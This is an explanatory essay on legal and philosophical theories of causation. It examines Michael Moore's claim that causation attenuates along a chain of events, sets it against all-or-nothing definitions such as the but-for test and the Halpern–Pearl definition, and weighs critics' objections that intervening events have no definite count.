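# Does causation weaken along a chain of events? Michael Moore's graded account and all-or-nothing definitions of actual cause

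## Actual causes, causal chains and the senses in which causation might have degrees

A child leaves a garden gate open. The dog wanders out into the road, a cyclist swerves to avoid it, and the bicycle knocks the mirror off a parked van. Each event causes the next, and most people would accept that leaving the gate open played some part in breaking the mirror. Is it less of a cause than the swerve, which happened just before the mirror broke?

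Philosophers call a series like this a causal chain, and each step from one event to the next is a link. Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, holds that an event is less of a cause of what follows the longer the chain between them. On that view the gate, three links back, is less of a cause than the swerve. Under most philosophical and formal definitions of causation, an event either is a cause or is not, and the gate and the swerve both count as causes.

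Whether causation has degrees is a separate question from whether it weakens along a chain. People with an all-or-nothing (or binary) view think that an event either is or is not a cause, with no degrees. People with a graded view, or in Moore's word a "scalar" one, think that one event can be more of a cause than another. Attenuation is the supposed fall in an event's degree of causation as the chain grows. It requires causation to have degrees, but someone can accept degrees and reject attenuation. For example, they could believe that a hard shove contributes more to a fall than a light one, and still deny that a shove contributes less for having come earlier.

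### Actual causation and the but-for test

Actual causation, also called token causation, is causation between particular events that happened. "The lightning strike caused the forest fire" is a claim about actual causation, whereas "Smoking causes cancer" describes a general pattern and leaves open what caused any one patient's illness. Degrees of causation are much less contested in the general case. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that actual causation does not come in degrees, yet they find it plausible that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity in the British population. Rates of disease can be compared within a population, but there are no such rates for a single event like the breaking of the van's mirror.

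The simplest test of actual causation is the but-for test, under which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A. If the child had shut the gate, the mirror would still be on the van, so leaving the gate open passes. The Supreme Court of the United States, in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), illustrated the test with a baseball game that the visiting team wins 1–0 through a home run by its first batter. The team would not have won without the home run, so the victory resulted from it. The Court added that the victory had many other necessary causes, including good pitching and the league's decision to schedule the game. The league must have made that decision well before the first pitch, but it passes the test just as the home run does.

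The but-for test counts so many things as causes that it has long bothered lawyers. *Causation in the Law*, Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. Oxygen in the air over England, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were all probably necessary for the defeat, yet we would be reluctant to call each of them a cause. One could respond that they are not causes at all, or that they are causes to a negligible degree. The but-for test by itself supports neither response, because it shows only that the defeat would not have happened without them.

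According to a further principle, transitivity, if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. If the open gate caused the dog's escape and the escape caused the swerve, the gate caused the swerve. Many philosophers accept the principle, but others reject it because of cases where the first event seems not to cause the last in any sense. Those cases, if genuine, do not show that causation weakens along a chain, because the first event in them is not a cause of the last to any degree.

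Courts first ask whether the defendant's act was a cause of the harm at all, which lawyers call cause in fact and usually decide by the but-for test. They then ask whether the act was a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm, by some further test, to carry liability. In another 2014 ruling, quoted by the Federalist Society, the Supreme Court described a proximate cause as "not just any cause, but one with a sufficient connection to the result". A sufficient connection is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the usual formulas: the cause must not be remote, it must be direct, it must not work by a freakish route, and the harm must have been foreseeable. Moore observes that lawyers often treat these as synonyms, although the decided cases show that they are not. If a man stabs a woman and she dies because her religion leads her to refuse medical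 treatment, the stabbing was plainly necessary for her death, but the court still has to decide whether it was the proximate cause.

Legal theorists dispute whether this second question is about causation or policy. Moore's position in that dispute explains much of the interest in degrees of causation. *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation* (Beebee 2013) describes his position as the view that when the law uses causal concepts to determine liability, it ought to be referring to a real, mind-independent relation. If so, "proximate" has to correspond to something in the causal facts, and a quantity that shrinks with distance along the causal chain would be an obvious candidate.

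(The vocabulary can mislead. The Supreme Court in *Burrage* uses "actual cause" for cause in fact, as the contrast to proximate cause. Philosophers use "actual causation" for any causation between particular events, and do not have the courts' two-part scheme in mind.)

### A forest fire in equations

Much recent work on actual causation uses structural-equation models. Such a model consists of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others, and it is used to work out what would happen if something were different. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, introduce the method with a forest fire. The three variables are L for a lightning strike, ML for an arsonist's dropping a lit match, and F for the fire. Each takes the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

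If either source of flame is enough to start the fire, the equation is F = max(L, ML), so there is a fire if at least one of L and ML is 1. If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is F = min(L, ML), and F is 1 only if L and ML are both 1. Factors outside the model, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind, set the values of L and ML. The model also assumes that dry undergrowth and oxygen are present.

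The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, in that the values on the right fix the value on the left but not the reverse. If a fire starts for some unrelated reason, it does not follow that lightning struck. Halpern and Hitchcock use the example of a barometer, where lower air pressure brings the reading down but pushing the needle up does not change the air pressure.

To find out what would have happened without the match, the modeller makes an intervention on the variable ML, replacing its equation with ML = 0 and leaving every other equation alone. Nothing upstream of ML changes, the lightning still strikes, and F takes the value its own equation now gives. Halpern and Hitchcock explain in their later paper *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) that an intervention need not be a human action; any independent process that overrides the variable's usual causes counts.

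Now let the lightning strike and the match fall on the same afternoon. The two versions of the model give these results:

| Intervention | Either is enough: F = max(L, ML) | Both are needed: F = min(L, ML) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fire | Fire |
| Match prevented (ML = 0) | Fire | No fire |
| Lightning prevented (L = 0) | Fire | No fire |
| Both prevented | No fire | No fire |

When the fire needs both the lightning and the match, the but-for test counts each as a cause, as one would expect. When either is enough, the test wrongly counts neither as a cause, because the forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent. Courts meet the same difficulty when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, and they have found it absurd to conclude that neither fire was a cause. The Halpern–Pearl definition, the best-known binary definition built on these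 models, counts both the lightning and the match as causes because the fire would have depended on each had the other been absent.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that it is not circular to define causation with a model already full of causal arrows, because the equations describe what would happen under every possible intervention, not what happened. Nobody can tell from F = max(L, ML) whether there was a fire or what started it. A definition of actual cause uses the equations together with the actual events to determine which of those events were causes. The result also depends on which variables the modeller chose. If the model leaves out unattended campfires, no campfire can count as a cause.

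### Four things "degrees of causation" might mean

People who argue about whether causation has degrees do not always mean the same thing. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, distinguishes four senses of the phrase "causation comes in degrees", using the example of an office party that turned out to be fun.

An event's degree of influence is how much it contributes to an effect compared with other causes at the same distance from that effect. For example, Suzy and Billy are both very funny and both helped make a party fun, but Billy may have contributed twice as much as Suzy. Demirtas, borrowing a term from the philosopher Robert Northcott, calls this the relative sense of degrees of causation, and nearly everyone who believes in such degrees accepts it. We can also compare contributions to separate events, for example by asking whether Lily did more for an equally good party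 next door than Billy did for this one.

**Near and distant causes compared.** Earlier that day the whole office learned that it was getting a raise, and people arrived at the party in a good mood. One can ask whether Billy's jokes did more for the party than the news of the raise, which lies further back in the chain. Attenuation is the proposal that a cause gets weaker at each link it passes through. Even on that proposal, the nearer cause is not always stronger. A distant event that started with enormous influence may still outweigh something small that happened a moment before the effect.

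In the absolute sense, a cause's degree is how much difference it made, without reference to any rival cause. An example is how much difference Suzy's presence made, given the good mood. Demirtas finds this sense intuitively plausible and knows of nobody who objects to it in particular, though it is unclear how many of those who believe causation comes in degrees mean to endorse it.

**An effect's being "more caused".** In this sense of degrees, the party's being fun could have been more or less caused, even if the party had been exactly as fun. Moore calls this idea "bizarre", although he describes causation as a scalar relation. The degrees he defends belong to causes, compared with other causes of the same effect.

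Demirtas argues that if causes in the same link can be compared, near and distant ones can be too. If the good news was a cause of the party's being fun, there is no evident reason why its influence cannot be compared with Billy's when Suzy's can. If transitivity sometimes fails, there will be fewer distant causes to compare, but there may still be some. This seems right, but it does not show that causation weakens along a chain, as Moore holds. One can accept that near and distant causes are comparable and still find, case by case, that distance makes no difference. Demirtas says explicitly that they would still be comparable if the dilution criterion were false.

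Authors classify the philosopher Alex Kaiserman's view differently. He denies that causation itself has degrees but accepts that causal contributions do. Baron and colleagues illustrate this with an example: if Alice and Bob surround a tree together, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob, but she may well have contributed more to the surrounding. Likewise, when several events together cause an outcome, Kaiserman holds that each either is or is not among its causes, though some contribute more than others. Baron and colleagues take him to deny that one thing can be "more of a cause" than another. Demirtas takes him to deny only that effects can be more or less caused, and counts him as accepting the relative sense. This disagreement matters little for the question about the gate, because "the swerve was more of a cause" and "the swerve contributed more" both rank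 the swerve above the gate.

### Why a yes-or-no question leaves room for degrees

A quick objection to degrees of causation is that the open gate either was a cause of the broken mirror or was not, so it makes no sense to call it less of a cause. Demirtas finds this objection in a 1980 article on comparative fault by the legal writer R. N. Pearson, who held that causation "exists or it does not" and that one does not speak of degrees of it.

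The first half of Pearson's remark is true, but the second half does not follow from it. Something either is or is not a cause by the law of excluded middle, the logical principle that every statement is either true or false. Demirtas compares causation to justified belief. A belief either is justified or it isn't, but philosophers commonly accept that some beliefs are more justified than others. A detective with one reliable witness may be justified in believing that the butler did it, and is more justified with a fingerprint as well.

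The comparison removes an objection to degrees of causation, but it doesn't show that causation has degrees. Excluded middle also holds for properties without degrees. A whole number is either prime or not, and no prime is more prime than another. So the yes-or-no form of the question doesn't settle whether being a cause is like being justified or like being prime. Demirtas accepts a version of this point, conceding that the main theories of causation neither entail degrees nor even strongly suggest them, and claiming only that they don't rule them out.

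The but-for test leaves room for degrees of causation. Suppose an orchard needs 1,000 apples picked, and Suzy picks 600 of them and Billy 400. The orchard would have fallen short if either had picked none, so each was a cause. But a larger portion of the outcome depended on Suzy, and Demirtas suggests that a believer in the but-for test could measure degrees of causation by that portion. The portions are easy to measure here because apples can be counted. Demirtas admits that they are harder to identify when several people kill someone, and the same is true when a mirror breaks all at once.

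Formal definitions can also have a second, graded layer. *Graded Causation and Defaults* starts from the Halpern–Pearl definition, which is binary, and adds a ranking of possible situations by how normal they are, so that one event can count as more of a cause than another. Similarly, "Leaving the gate open was a cause of the broken mirror" could be true without qualification, whether or not the swerve was more of a cause.

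## Moore's claim that causation weakens along a chain

Moore holds that causation itself comes in degrees, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock add degrees to an all-or-nothing relation by ranking situations by normality. His fullest statement is *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), a book about what causation would have to be like for the law's use of it to make sense. Part of his answer is that causation "peters out" as the chain of events gets longer.

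Lawyers need some account of causation because so much liability depends on it. In an earlier article with the same title as the book, Moore writes that in torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and in contracts, we are each liable only for harms we have caused by breaching our legal duties. Some criminal statutes mention causing explicitly, for example by punishing any act that has caused abuse to a child.

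Moore's view of justice leads him to want "cause" in these rules to refer to something that exists regardless of what judges think about policy. As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retributive justice requires punishing people who culpably cause harm, and corrective justice requires them to compensate the people they harmed. Neither requirement applies to someone who did not in fact cause the harm, however useful it would be to hold them liable.

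The American Legal Realists, who were not realists in the philosopher's sense, took the opposite view, that judges weigh social interests, decide who should pay, and then attach the label "proximate cause" to the decision. Moore concedes that someone who wants tort law only to give people efficient incentives can let policy fix the meaning of "cause". For that purpose it may be enough that an act raised the probability of the harm.

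According to Beebee's review of Moore's book, if no real relation matched the way lawyers describe causation, Moore would either base liability on something other than causation or change legal doctrine to fit the best theory of causation. He is therefore willing to say that courts are mistaken about causation, and he does say this about intervening causes.

### Bacon, Smith and Beale

Long before Moore, lawyers thought that remote causes count for less. The term "proximate cause" goes back to Francis Bacon, who used the Latin *causa proxima* in the first of his maxims of law (1630). Moore thinks such a test of nearness is based on the idea that causation comes in degrees and weakens over time.

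In 1911 the legal writer Jeremiah Smith proposed the "substantial factor" test, under which a defendant is liable only if the act contributed substantially to the harm. On Moore's reading, Smith took causation to be a primitive, which can't be analysed into anything simpler. Smith thought one could add only that causation comes in degrees, so courts can ignore contributions below some vague threshold. Critics complained that a jury learns almost nothing from this test, and its defenders replied that there is little more to learn about what causation is.

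Joseph Beale, writing in 1895 and 1920, was one of several theorists who hoped to do better by looking for causation in matter in motion, energy and force. On this approach, if two people wound a victim who then bleeds to death, each wound is a cause because it did some of the physical work, and the larger wound did more of it. Moore finds the legal writers' use of "energy" and "force" elusive, and he thinks their test is the same as Smith's unless someone can explain what they mean.

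According to Beebee, Moore holds that particular causal relations do not reduce to general laws, but is neutral on whether they reduce to something physical, such as a transfer of energy, or are primitive.

Neither picture implies that causation weakens along a chain, so attenuation has to be a further claim. A dropped match releases very little energy and the forest fire it starts releases an enormous amount, so a measure based on energy could rise along a chain as well as fall. If causation is instead a primitive relation that comes in degrees, nothing follows about how the degree changes from one link to the next.

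### Two claims under one word

Beebee distinguishes two claims that Moore makes in calling causation "scalar". The first, which she calls limited transitivity, is that causation attenuates, or "tires", through its links, so an event many links back is less of a cause than it would have been closer to the effect. The second is that causes at about the same distance from an effect can influence it to different degrees. In Moore's example, two defendants each strike a victim, who dies from loss of blood. He writes that it seems to make sense to call the blow that drew more blood more of a cause of the death.

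Someone could accept either claim without the other. The earlier example of the hard and the light shove involved degrees of influence but no attenuation. A juror who believed only in attenuation would discount the contribution of a person who handed over one of the weapons an hour earlier, but would count the two blows as equal even if one drew more blood.

Moore accepts both claims, so on his view how much of a cause something is depends on its initial strength and on how far its influence had to travel. Demirtas reports that, in a 2013 reply to his reviewers, Moore calls the comparison between causes at the same distance the more basic of the two comparisons and allows that a cause with great initial strength can outweigh a nearer one even after it has weakened. The number of links alone therefore shows which of two causes was greater only if they started out equally strong.

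### Counting events, not years

Moore proposes, in a passage of the book that Beebee quotes, that a cause loses strength "in proportion to the number of events" that transmit it. In the story of the garden gate, the influence of the open gate passes through the dog's escape and the cyclist's swerve before it reaches the mirror, whereas the swerve affects the mirror directly.

"In proportion to" could mean more than one thing. Suppose an event starts with a strength of 1. If it loses a fixed amount at each later event, say 0.1, nothing is left after ten events, so a sufficiently remote event is not a cause at all. If it instead loses a fixed fraction of what remains, say a tenth, its strength is about 0.35 after ten events and 0.12 after twenty, and it never reaches zero. A remote event is then always a very slight cause, and a court that wants to disregard it has to pick a cut-off.

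Some of Moore's wording fits each version. He writes that a long chain becomes "too attenuated to support judgements of transitivity", which suggests that the first event stops being a cause of the last. But he also describes the court's task as drawing a line on a scale of causal contribution, which implies that some contributions fall below the line. Perhaps the most natural reading is that the strength falls gradually and below some vague level we no longer call the event a cause.

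The fixed-fraction version also shows how a distant cause can win. Take an event with an initial strength of 10 whose influence passes through twenty events, and a rival with a strength of 1 whose influence passes through one. At a loss of a tenth each time, the distant event arrives with a strength of about 1.2 and the rival with 0.9. (The numbers are only for illustration. Moore's formula has no rate of loss and no unit of strength.)

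In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Moore calls distance in space and time "perhaps a serviceable proxy" for what he thinks could really be relevant, which is how many events or states of affairs transmit the cause's influence to the effect. Baron and colleagues, who criticize the account, misread him when they write that he links degrees of causation to temporal distance, so that, roughly, one event is more of a cause than another just when it is closer in time to the effect. The misreading is understandable, since Moore often discusses remoteness in time. Their description also leaves out initial strength, and with it Moore's view that the more distant event is sometimes more of a cause.

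Moore has good reason not to rely on time or space themselves. Lawyers have long objected that neither affects how much someone contributed to a harm. In *People v. Botkin*, poisoned candy travelled a great distance from California to its victim, and it is hard to believe that the poisoner would have been more of a cause of the death if the victim had lived next door. Another standard example is a bomb that lies underground for many years before it explodes and injures someone. Justice Cardozo answered such objections by appealing to strong community sentiment that distance matters. Moore hopes to do better by counting events.

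Measuring remoteness by time and measuring it by the number of intervening events can give opposite results. The bomb may lie in the ground for forty years while nothing relevant happens to it. A line of fifty dominoes falls within a few seconds, but the influence of the first push has to pass through forty-nine falls to reach the last domino. Burying the bomb is therefore by far the more remote cause in time, while the push is more remote in number of events. Forty quiet years do not seem to make the person who buried the bomb any less of a cause of the injury. It is much less obvious whether the push is a weak cause of the last domino's fall, since each domino hits the next about as hard as the one before hit it.

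### Tired out or crowded out

Moore's best-known example is Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon with his army in 49 BC, at the start of a civil war. Suppose you lose business today because someone broke a contract and revealed trade secrets. Caesar's crossing may well have been necessary for your loss, since history would have gone very differently without it. But Moore writes in the book that, as a cause, it will "compete poorly" with the breach of contract. In the encyclopedia entry, he uses a different effect, the reader's reading of the entry. He says Caesar's responsibility for that has faded away because "so many other events have also contributed".

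These phrases suggest a different mechanism from the one in the event-count measure. A cause that "tires" loses some strength at every link, whatever else is going on (loss per link). A cause can also have a small share because many other things helped to bring about the effect (dilution). Moore's texts contain both mechanisms, and he does not distinguish them.

Suppose that at each step one independent co-cause joins the chain and contributes as much to the next event as the chain does. After one link, the first event's share is diluted to 1/2. The event it half produced then supplies only half of the next one, so its share falls to 1/4 after two links, 1/8 after three, and (1/2)ⁿ after n. If no co-causes join, the share stays at 1 however long the chain gets. The table compares this halving with a loss of a tenth per link.

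| Links from the first event | Loss per link only (a tenth each time) | Dilution only (one equal co-cause per link) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1/1,024 | 1 |

The first event's share falls this steeply because each new contributor counts as much as everything that has come down the chain so far. If each new contributor instead counts the same as the first event and every other contributor, the first event's share falls to 1/2, 1/3, then 1/4, and is still 1/11 after ten links. The choice makes a large difference for a chain of ordinary length, though Caesar's share is negligible either way, given two thousand years of other contributors.

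Moore has also specified that co-causes compete with a defendant's act only if they are independent of it, meaning that they are not effects of that act. Suppose a falling stone dislodges two others, which together crush a fence, each supplying half the force. Neither of the two reduces the first stone's causal contribution, because the first stone dislodged them both.

Dilution follows from Moore's other claim, that causes at the same distance differ in influence, together with a rule for multiplying shares along the chain. It does not require causation itself to weaken with distance, nor does it require a long chain. If nine equal co-causes join the first event at a single link, its share falls at once to a tenth, which is less than the eighth it would keep after three links with one equal co-cause joining at each. One could therefore accept everything in the Caesar example and still deny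 that a cause weakens along a chain that no other causes join.

Moore could reply that every link in a chain has other contributing causes. A domino knocks over the next one partly because the next one is close enough to hit, and partly because of gravity. If every such background condition counts as a co-cause, causation is diluted at every link, and the number of links roughly indicates how much. But then the swerve that broke the van's mirror also had many co-causes (the van, the width of the road, the bicycle's handlebars), and even the last event before an effect would have only a tiny share in causing it.

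### What attenuation is meant to replace

Moore thinks that proximate causes and mere causes in fact differ only in degree. In a sentence that Baron and colleagues quote, he writes that the law has only to "draw the line for liability somewhere" on this scale. The boundary is vague, like the one between middle age and old age, but it separates larger amounts of a real quantity from smaller ones. Moore applies this view to a driver whose earlier speeding brought a streetcar to the spot where a tree fell on it. He concludes that too many events separated the speeding from the injury.

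Moore wants to do something similar for intervening causes. Under existing doctrine, certain later events, chiefly voluntary human acts and extraordinary natural events, break the causal chain. He denies that anything in nature breaks chains in this way. He suggests that courts respond instead to the "sheer numbers of events" between the act and the harm, none of which has to be special.

One of Moore's own examples shows how rough a substitute counting events is. A man sets explosives against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, and the fuse goes out. Then lightning relights it, or a passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under standard doctrine, the man did not legally cause the guard's death. But the relighting adds only an event or two to the chain, and a long fuse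 that burned without interruption might involve just as many events. A court that counted events would have little reason to treat the two cases differently.

Dilution does better here, because the lightning is a large contribution that does not depend on the man and so competes with what he did. Moore points out that his requirement of independence duplicates one in existing doctrine, under which a later actor breaks the chain only by acting independently of any motive that the defendant supplied. The stranger is a harder case, because the sight of the bomb prompted the relighting. If that makes the stranger's act an effect of the man's, the two acts cannot compete, and the man remains a substantial cause of a death for which courts would not hold him responsible.

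The most ambitious use of attenuation concerns accomplices. Criminal lawyers distinguish the principal, who commits the crime, from an accomplice, who helps. Suppose one person loads a gun, or lures the victim to a dark alley, and another shoots the victim. If the gunman's voluntary act breaks the causal chain, the helper did not cause the death, so the helper's liability must rest on something other than causation. Moore (2007), in *Causing, Aiding, and the Superfluity of Accomplice Liability*, counts this argument among the bad reasons for treating accomplices separately. Another bad reason is that an accomplice can be liable without having been necessary for the harm, whereas a cause must be necessary. A third is that accomplices cause harms only in some secondary and "anemic" sense.

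Without intervening causes, the person who loaded the gun can count as a cause of the death. Moore concludes in the 2009 book that the same causal contribution should be enough to make someone liable as either a principal or an accomplice. The difference between the two becomes one of degree. Beebee explains how both of Moore's claims contribute to this difference. An accomplice who acts first is always further back in the chain, and usually has less influence as well, since luring someone to an alley generally contributes less to a killing than firing the shot.

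"Usually" allows exceptions, and because of them it matters which mechanism Moore has in mind. Suppose an organiser plans a murder for months and hires a gunman. Many people would call the organiser at least as much of a cause as the gunman. If an event's degree is its share of the effect, and the organiser affects the death only through the gunman's shot, the organiser's share can't be larger than the shot's. To rank the organiser higher, Moore would need initial strength to be a separate quantity that can be greater for the plan than for the shot and can persist through the shot. In his remark about initial strength, he allows for this but doesn't explain what the quantity is.

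In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner objected to putting accomplices and principals on one scale. He argued that accomplices contribute "to and through the acts of their principals", and do so in different ways that Moore's account does not provide for. On this "causal pluralism", the helper and the gunman may both have contributed causally even if there is no single quantity of which the gunman contributed more. The worry seems reasonable, because persuading a man to shoot and loading his gun are very different acts, and it isn't clear that either comes a fixed distance below pulling the trigger.

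### From legal practice to the nature of causation

Why believe that causation weakens along a chain in the first place? Moore's reasons are scattered over the book and the encyclopedia entry, but assembled they run roughly as follows:

1. People deserve punishment, or owe compensation, for harms they really caused, so liability should depend on real causation.
2. Courts treat causal responsibility as fading when a harm is remote, and ordinary people make the same judgement about Caesar.
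3. These judgements are good evidence about what causation is like.
4. The best account of what they respond to is the number of events between cause and effect.
5. Therefore causation itself weakens as that number grows.

The Legal Realists are not alone in disputing the first premise. Moore estimates, as Demirtas notes, that only about half of philosophers think that what a person causes adds to their moral responsibility. The legal theorist Larry Alexander is among those who don't. But this premise only explains why lawyers should care about attenuation, and whether causation weakens along a chain doesn't depend on what anyone deserves.

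Moore can cite a good deal of law for the second premise, though most of it supports only the more general claim that causation has degrees. His encyclopedia entry lists several doctrines that presuppose degrees. Courts sometimes use the strength of the causal connection, along with degrees of fault, to divide liability among several wrongdoers. They also seem to rely on degrees of causation when someone pleads that they did harm to avoid a greater evil, for example where the person merely redirected an existing danger or hastened a harm that was about to happen anyway. Only the last item on the list, the "petering out" of causal contribution in cases of simple remoteness, concerns long chains.

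Moore's argument depends mostly on the third premise. He says in the book that he will argue in chapters five and six that causation comes in degrees. Beebee found that those chapters describe how the law appeals to degrees of causation but don't argue that the law is right to do so. Demirtas, who agrees with Moore that causation has degrees, found little more. Moore's remaining support is an appeal to common sense about cases like Caesar's.

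That appeal is awkward for Moore, because he does not generally defer to courts or common sense about causation. He thinks courts are wrong to believe in intervening causes, although many decided cases rely on them. He also criticises legal theorists who build their accounts on the ordinary concept of causation, because he thinks responsibility should depend on what causation is, not on common views about it. In *Causation*, Wright (2016) makes the related objection that Moore relies heavily on supposed common intuitions but insists that omissions cannot be causes, even though the same intuitions often support treating omissions as causes, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant.

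A fair reply is that judgements can be evidence without being infallible, so a theorist may keep those that fit the best account of causation and discard the rest, as people do with evidence in most subjects. But Moore then needs something in the account of causation, besides the judgements, that favours fading over breaking, and neither of the two pictures he leaves open supplies it. The judgements also do not all support his view. Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, grants for the sake of argument that causation matters to what offenders deserve, but still concludes that Moore's scalar notion of it produces counterintuitive results.

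Someone who trusts the judgements about remote causes can still resist the fourth premise. Dilution would explain the verdict on Caesar at least as well as a loss at each link, and a judge who cut off liability for policy reasons would reach the same verdict. Moore himself is tentative about the premise. In the encyclopedia entry, he writes only that the number of events "could be relevant" to the degree of causal contribution. Beebee doubts that there is such a number, which the premise requires.

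## Whether the weakening can be measured

Beebee's doubt about the number of events between a cause and its effect arises because the word "event" doesn't tell us what counts as one event. Words like "wedding" and "shot" do, so we can count the weddings in a year or the shots that hit a victim. But a wedding contains other events, such as the vows and the bride's entrance, and her entrance contains each of her steps. Unless this division stops somewhere, infinitely many events separate any cause from its effect.

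### One shooting, three events or twelve

Suppose a man pulls a trigger and kills someone across the room. A short description of the case has three events between his act and the death, and a longer one divides the same three into twelve.

| Short description | Long description |
|---|---|
| The gun fires | The hammer drops; it strikes the firing pin; the pin dents the primer; the primer ignites; the powder burns; gas drives the bullet out of the barrel |
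| The bullet hits the victim | The bullet crosses the room; it breaks the skin; it tears an artery |
| The victim bleeds heavily | Blood leaves the artery; the victim's blood pressure falls; the brain runs short of oxygen |

If a cause loses a tenth of its remaining strength at each event, pulling the trigger causes the death with a strength of 0.73 on the short description and 0.28 on the long one, although both describe the same gun, bullet and wound. If it loses a fixed 0.1 at each event instead, it has 0.7 left after three events and nothing after ten, so on the long description the gunman did not cause the death.

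Comparisons with other killings also depend on how many events the shooting has. A poisoner whose act passes through six events has a causal strength of 0.53. The poisoner is then less of a cause of one death than the gunman is of the other if the shooting has three events, but more of a cause if it has twelve.

Someone who defends counting events could say that smaller events weaken causation less. If the firing of the gun reduces its strength by a tenth, each of the firing's six parts reduces it by about 1.7 per cent, and both descriptions give the same total. But then the total depends on how much strength is lost over each stretch of the process, whatever the number of events, and Moore would need some other quantity to determine that loss. If the quantity is duration, he is back to measuring remoteness by time, which gives the wrong result for the buried bomb.

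Dilution, the other mechanism in Moore's texts, can withstand Beebee's point about counting, but only if there is some way to measure contributions. Dividing the firing of the gun into six events adds no independent contributor, so the gunman's share of the death stays the same. But if every contributor gets an equal share, the shares still depend on how contributors are counted, since a windy afternoon could be one contributor or fifty gusts. This problem disappears if each contributor's share depends on how much it contributes, because the fifty gusts together contribute exactly as much as the windy afternoon.

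### Is there a right level of description?

The count could still work if there were one correct way to divide a process into events. Keil, in *Making Causal Counterfactuals More Singular, and More Appropriate for Use in Law*, credits Moore with taking seriously the debates about identity conditions for events, that is, about when two descriptions pick out the same event.

Identity conditions might settle whether pulling the trigger and killing the victim are one event or two, but they would not give us a reason to count the wedding and ignore the hymns, if both are events. Philosophers also disagree about what to count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, different philosophers take causes and effects to be events, facts, states of affairs or the values of variables, among other things.

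Counting the smallest events may not work, because there may be no smallest events. Hall's *2 concepts of causation* describes a thesis called locality, on which causes reach their effects through "spatiotemporally continuous sequences of causal intermediates". Between any two points in a continuous sequence there are infinitely many others. If time instead came in indivisible steps, the number of events would be finite but would grow with duration. The buried bomb would pass through a new state at every step, each helping to cause the next, so forty quiet years would enormously weaken the burial's causal contribution. Moore turned to counting events partly to avoid that result.

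A more promising rule is to count an event only when one object acts on another. This fits the way people naturally divide up the garden-gate story, and it gives forty-nine events for the line of dominoes and almost none for the bomb. But the count depends on what is treated as a single object. A witness would count a gun as one object, while a gunsmith would count dozens of parts. The rule also does not explain why causation should weaken when one object acts on another.

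Courts could adopt a convention, such as counting the events that a sensible witness would mention. Two judges might then reach the same number, but the number would depend on how people describe events. A Legal Realist could accept that, but Moore cannot, because he wants liability to depend on real causation.

A count also needs a rule for things that don't happen. In many guns, the trigger moves a catch out of the way, and the hammer drops because nothing holds it back. Moore denies that absences are causes. *Moore on Causation and Responsibility* (Wright 2014), an essay on Moore's book by the legal scholar Richard Wright, argues that absences are part of every causal chain involving human action and defends a rival account on which they can be causes. If Wright is correct about the chains and Moore about absences, then even the short chain from trigger to death has a gap, and it is unclear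 how to count across it.

Moore has had many opportunities to supply a rule for counting events. The University of Illinois' *Michael Moore Vita* (2018) lists three journal symposia and a volume of essays on his book between 2011 and 2014. Together they contained twenty-six reviews, including Beebee's, and Moore replied in each symposium and in the volume. Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites work from as late as 2023, doesn't explain how to count events.

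### A ranking without amounts

Beebee accepts that, if causation weakens along a chain, we can at least rank the causes within a single chain. Suppose one person loads a gun and another fires it. Everything between the firing and the death also lies between the loading and the death, so the loading is further from the death however finely we describe the chain. The person who loaded the gun is therefore less of a cause, leaving aside any difference in the causes' initial strength.

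A ranking of this kind gives the order of causal contributions but not their sizes, and Beebee thinks the law needs the sizes for two reasons. One is sentencing. If an accomplice's sentence depends on how much the accomplice caused the death, a judge has to know whether that was nearly as much as the gunman did or a hundredth as much. The gunman ranks above the accomplice in both cases, so the ranking can't settle which is true.

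The other reason is that courts have to treat different cases consistently. Suppose a court has decided that the streetcar driver's speeding was too remote from the passenger's injury. It then hears the case of a shipyard worker who was exposed to asbestos and developed mesothelioma, a cancer, years later. To be consistent, the court needs to know whether the exposure is more remote from the cancer than the speeding was from the injury. Neither chain contains the other, so ranking the events within each doesn't help. Beebee compares this to knowing that Birmingham is a long way from Brisbane and Aachen a long way from Auckland. Without measuring, we can't tell which pair is further apart.

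Beebee may be asking for slightly too much. People compare the severity of injuries in different cases without a unit of severity, and courts could treat remoteness consistently if they had a single ranking of all cases. They would need to measure the amount of causal contribution only if they set sentences in proportion to it. But counting events doesn't provide a single ranking either, as the example of the gunman and the poisoner showed.

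Remoteness in events has no definite measure, and this is a problem even though Moore wants only a vague line for liability, like the one between middle age and old age. The boundary of old age is vague, but we can still find out which of two people is older because age is measured in years.

Moore may concede some of this in a 2012 reply to two critics, the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan. Demirtas reads him as possibly pessimistic about comparing degrees of causation across separate cases, though it isn't clear that Moore has this comparison in mind. If he does give up on comparing separate cases, he will have trouble drawing one line for liability, since that requires placing different cases on the same scale.

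Moore could respond by comparing a defendant's act only with the other causes of the same harm, as he does when he says that Caesar's crossing competes poorly with a breach of contract. Causal shares can be compared across cases, because a tenth is less than a third whatever the harm is. But to work out the shares, a court needs to know how much each cause contributed, and ranking the causes along a chain doesn't show that.

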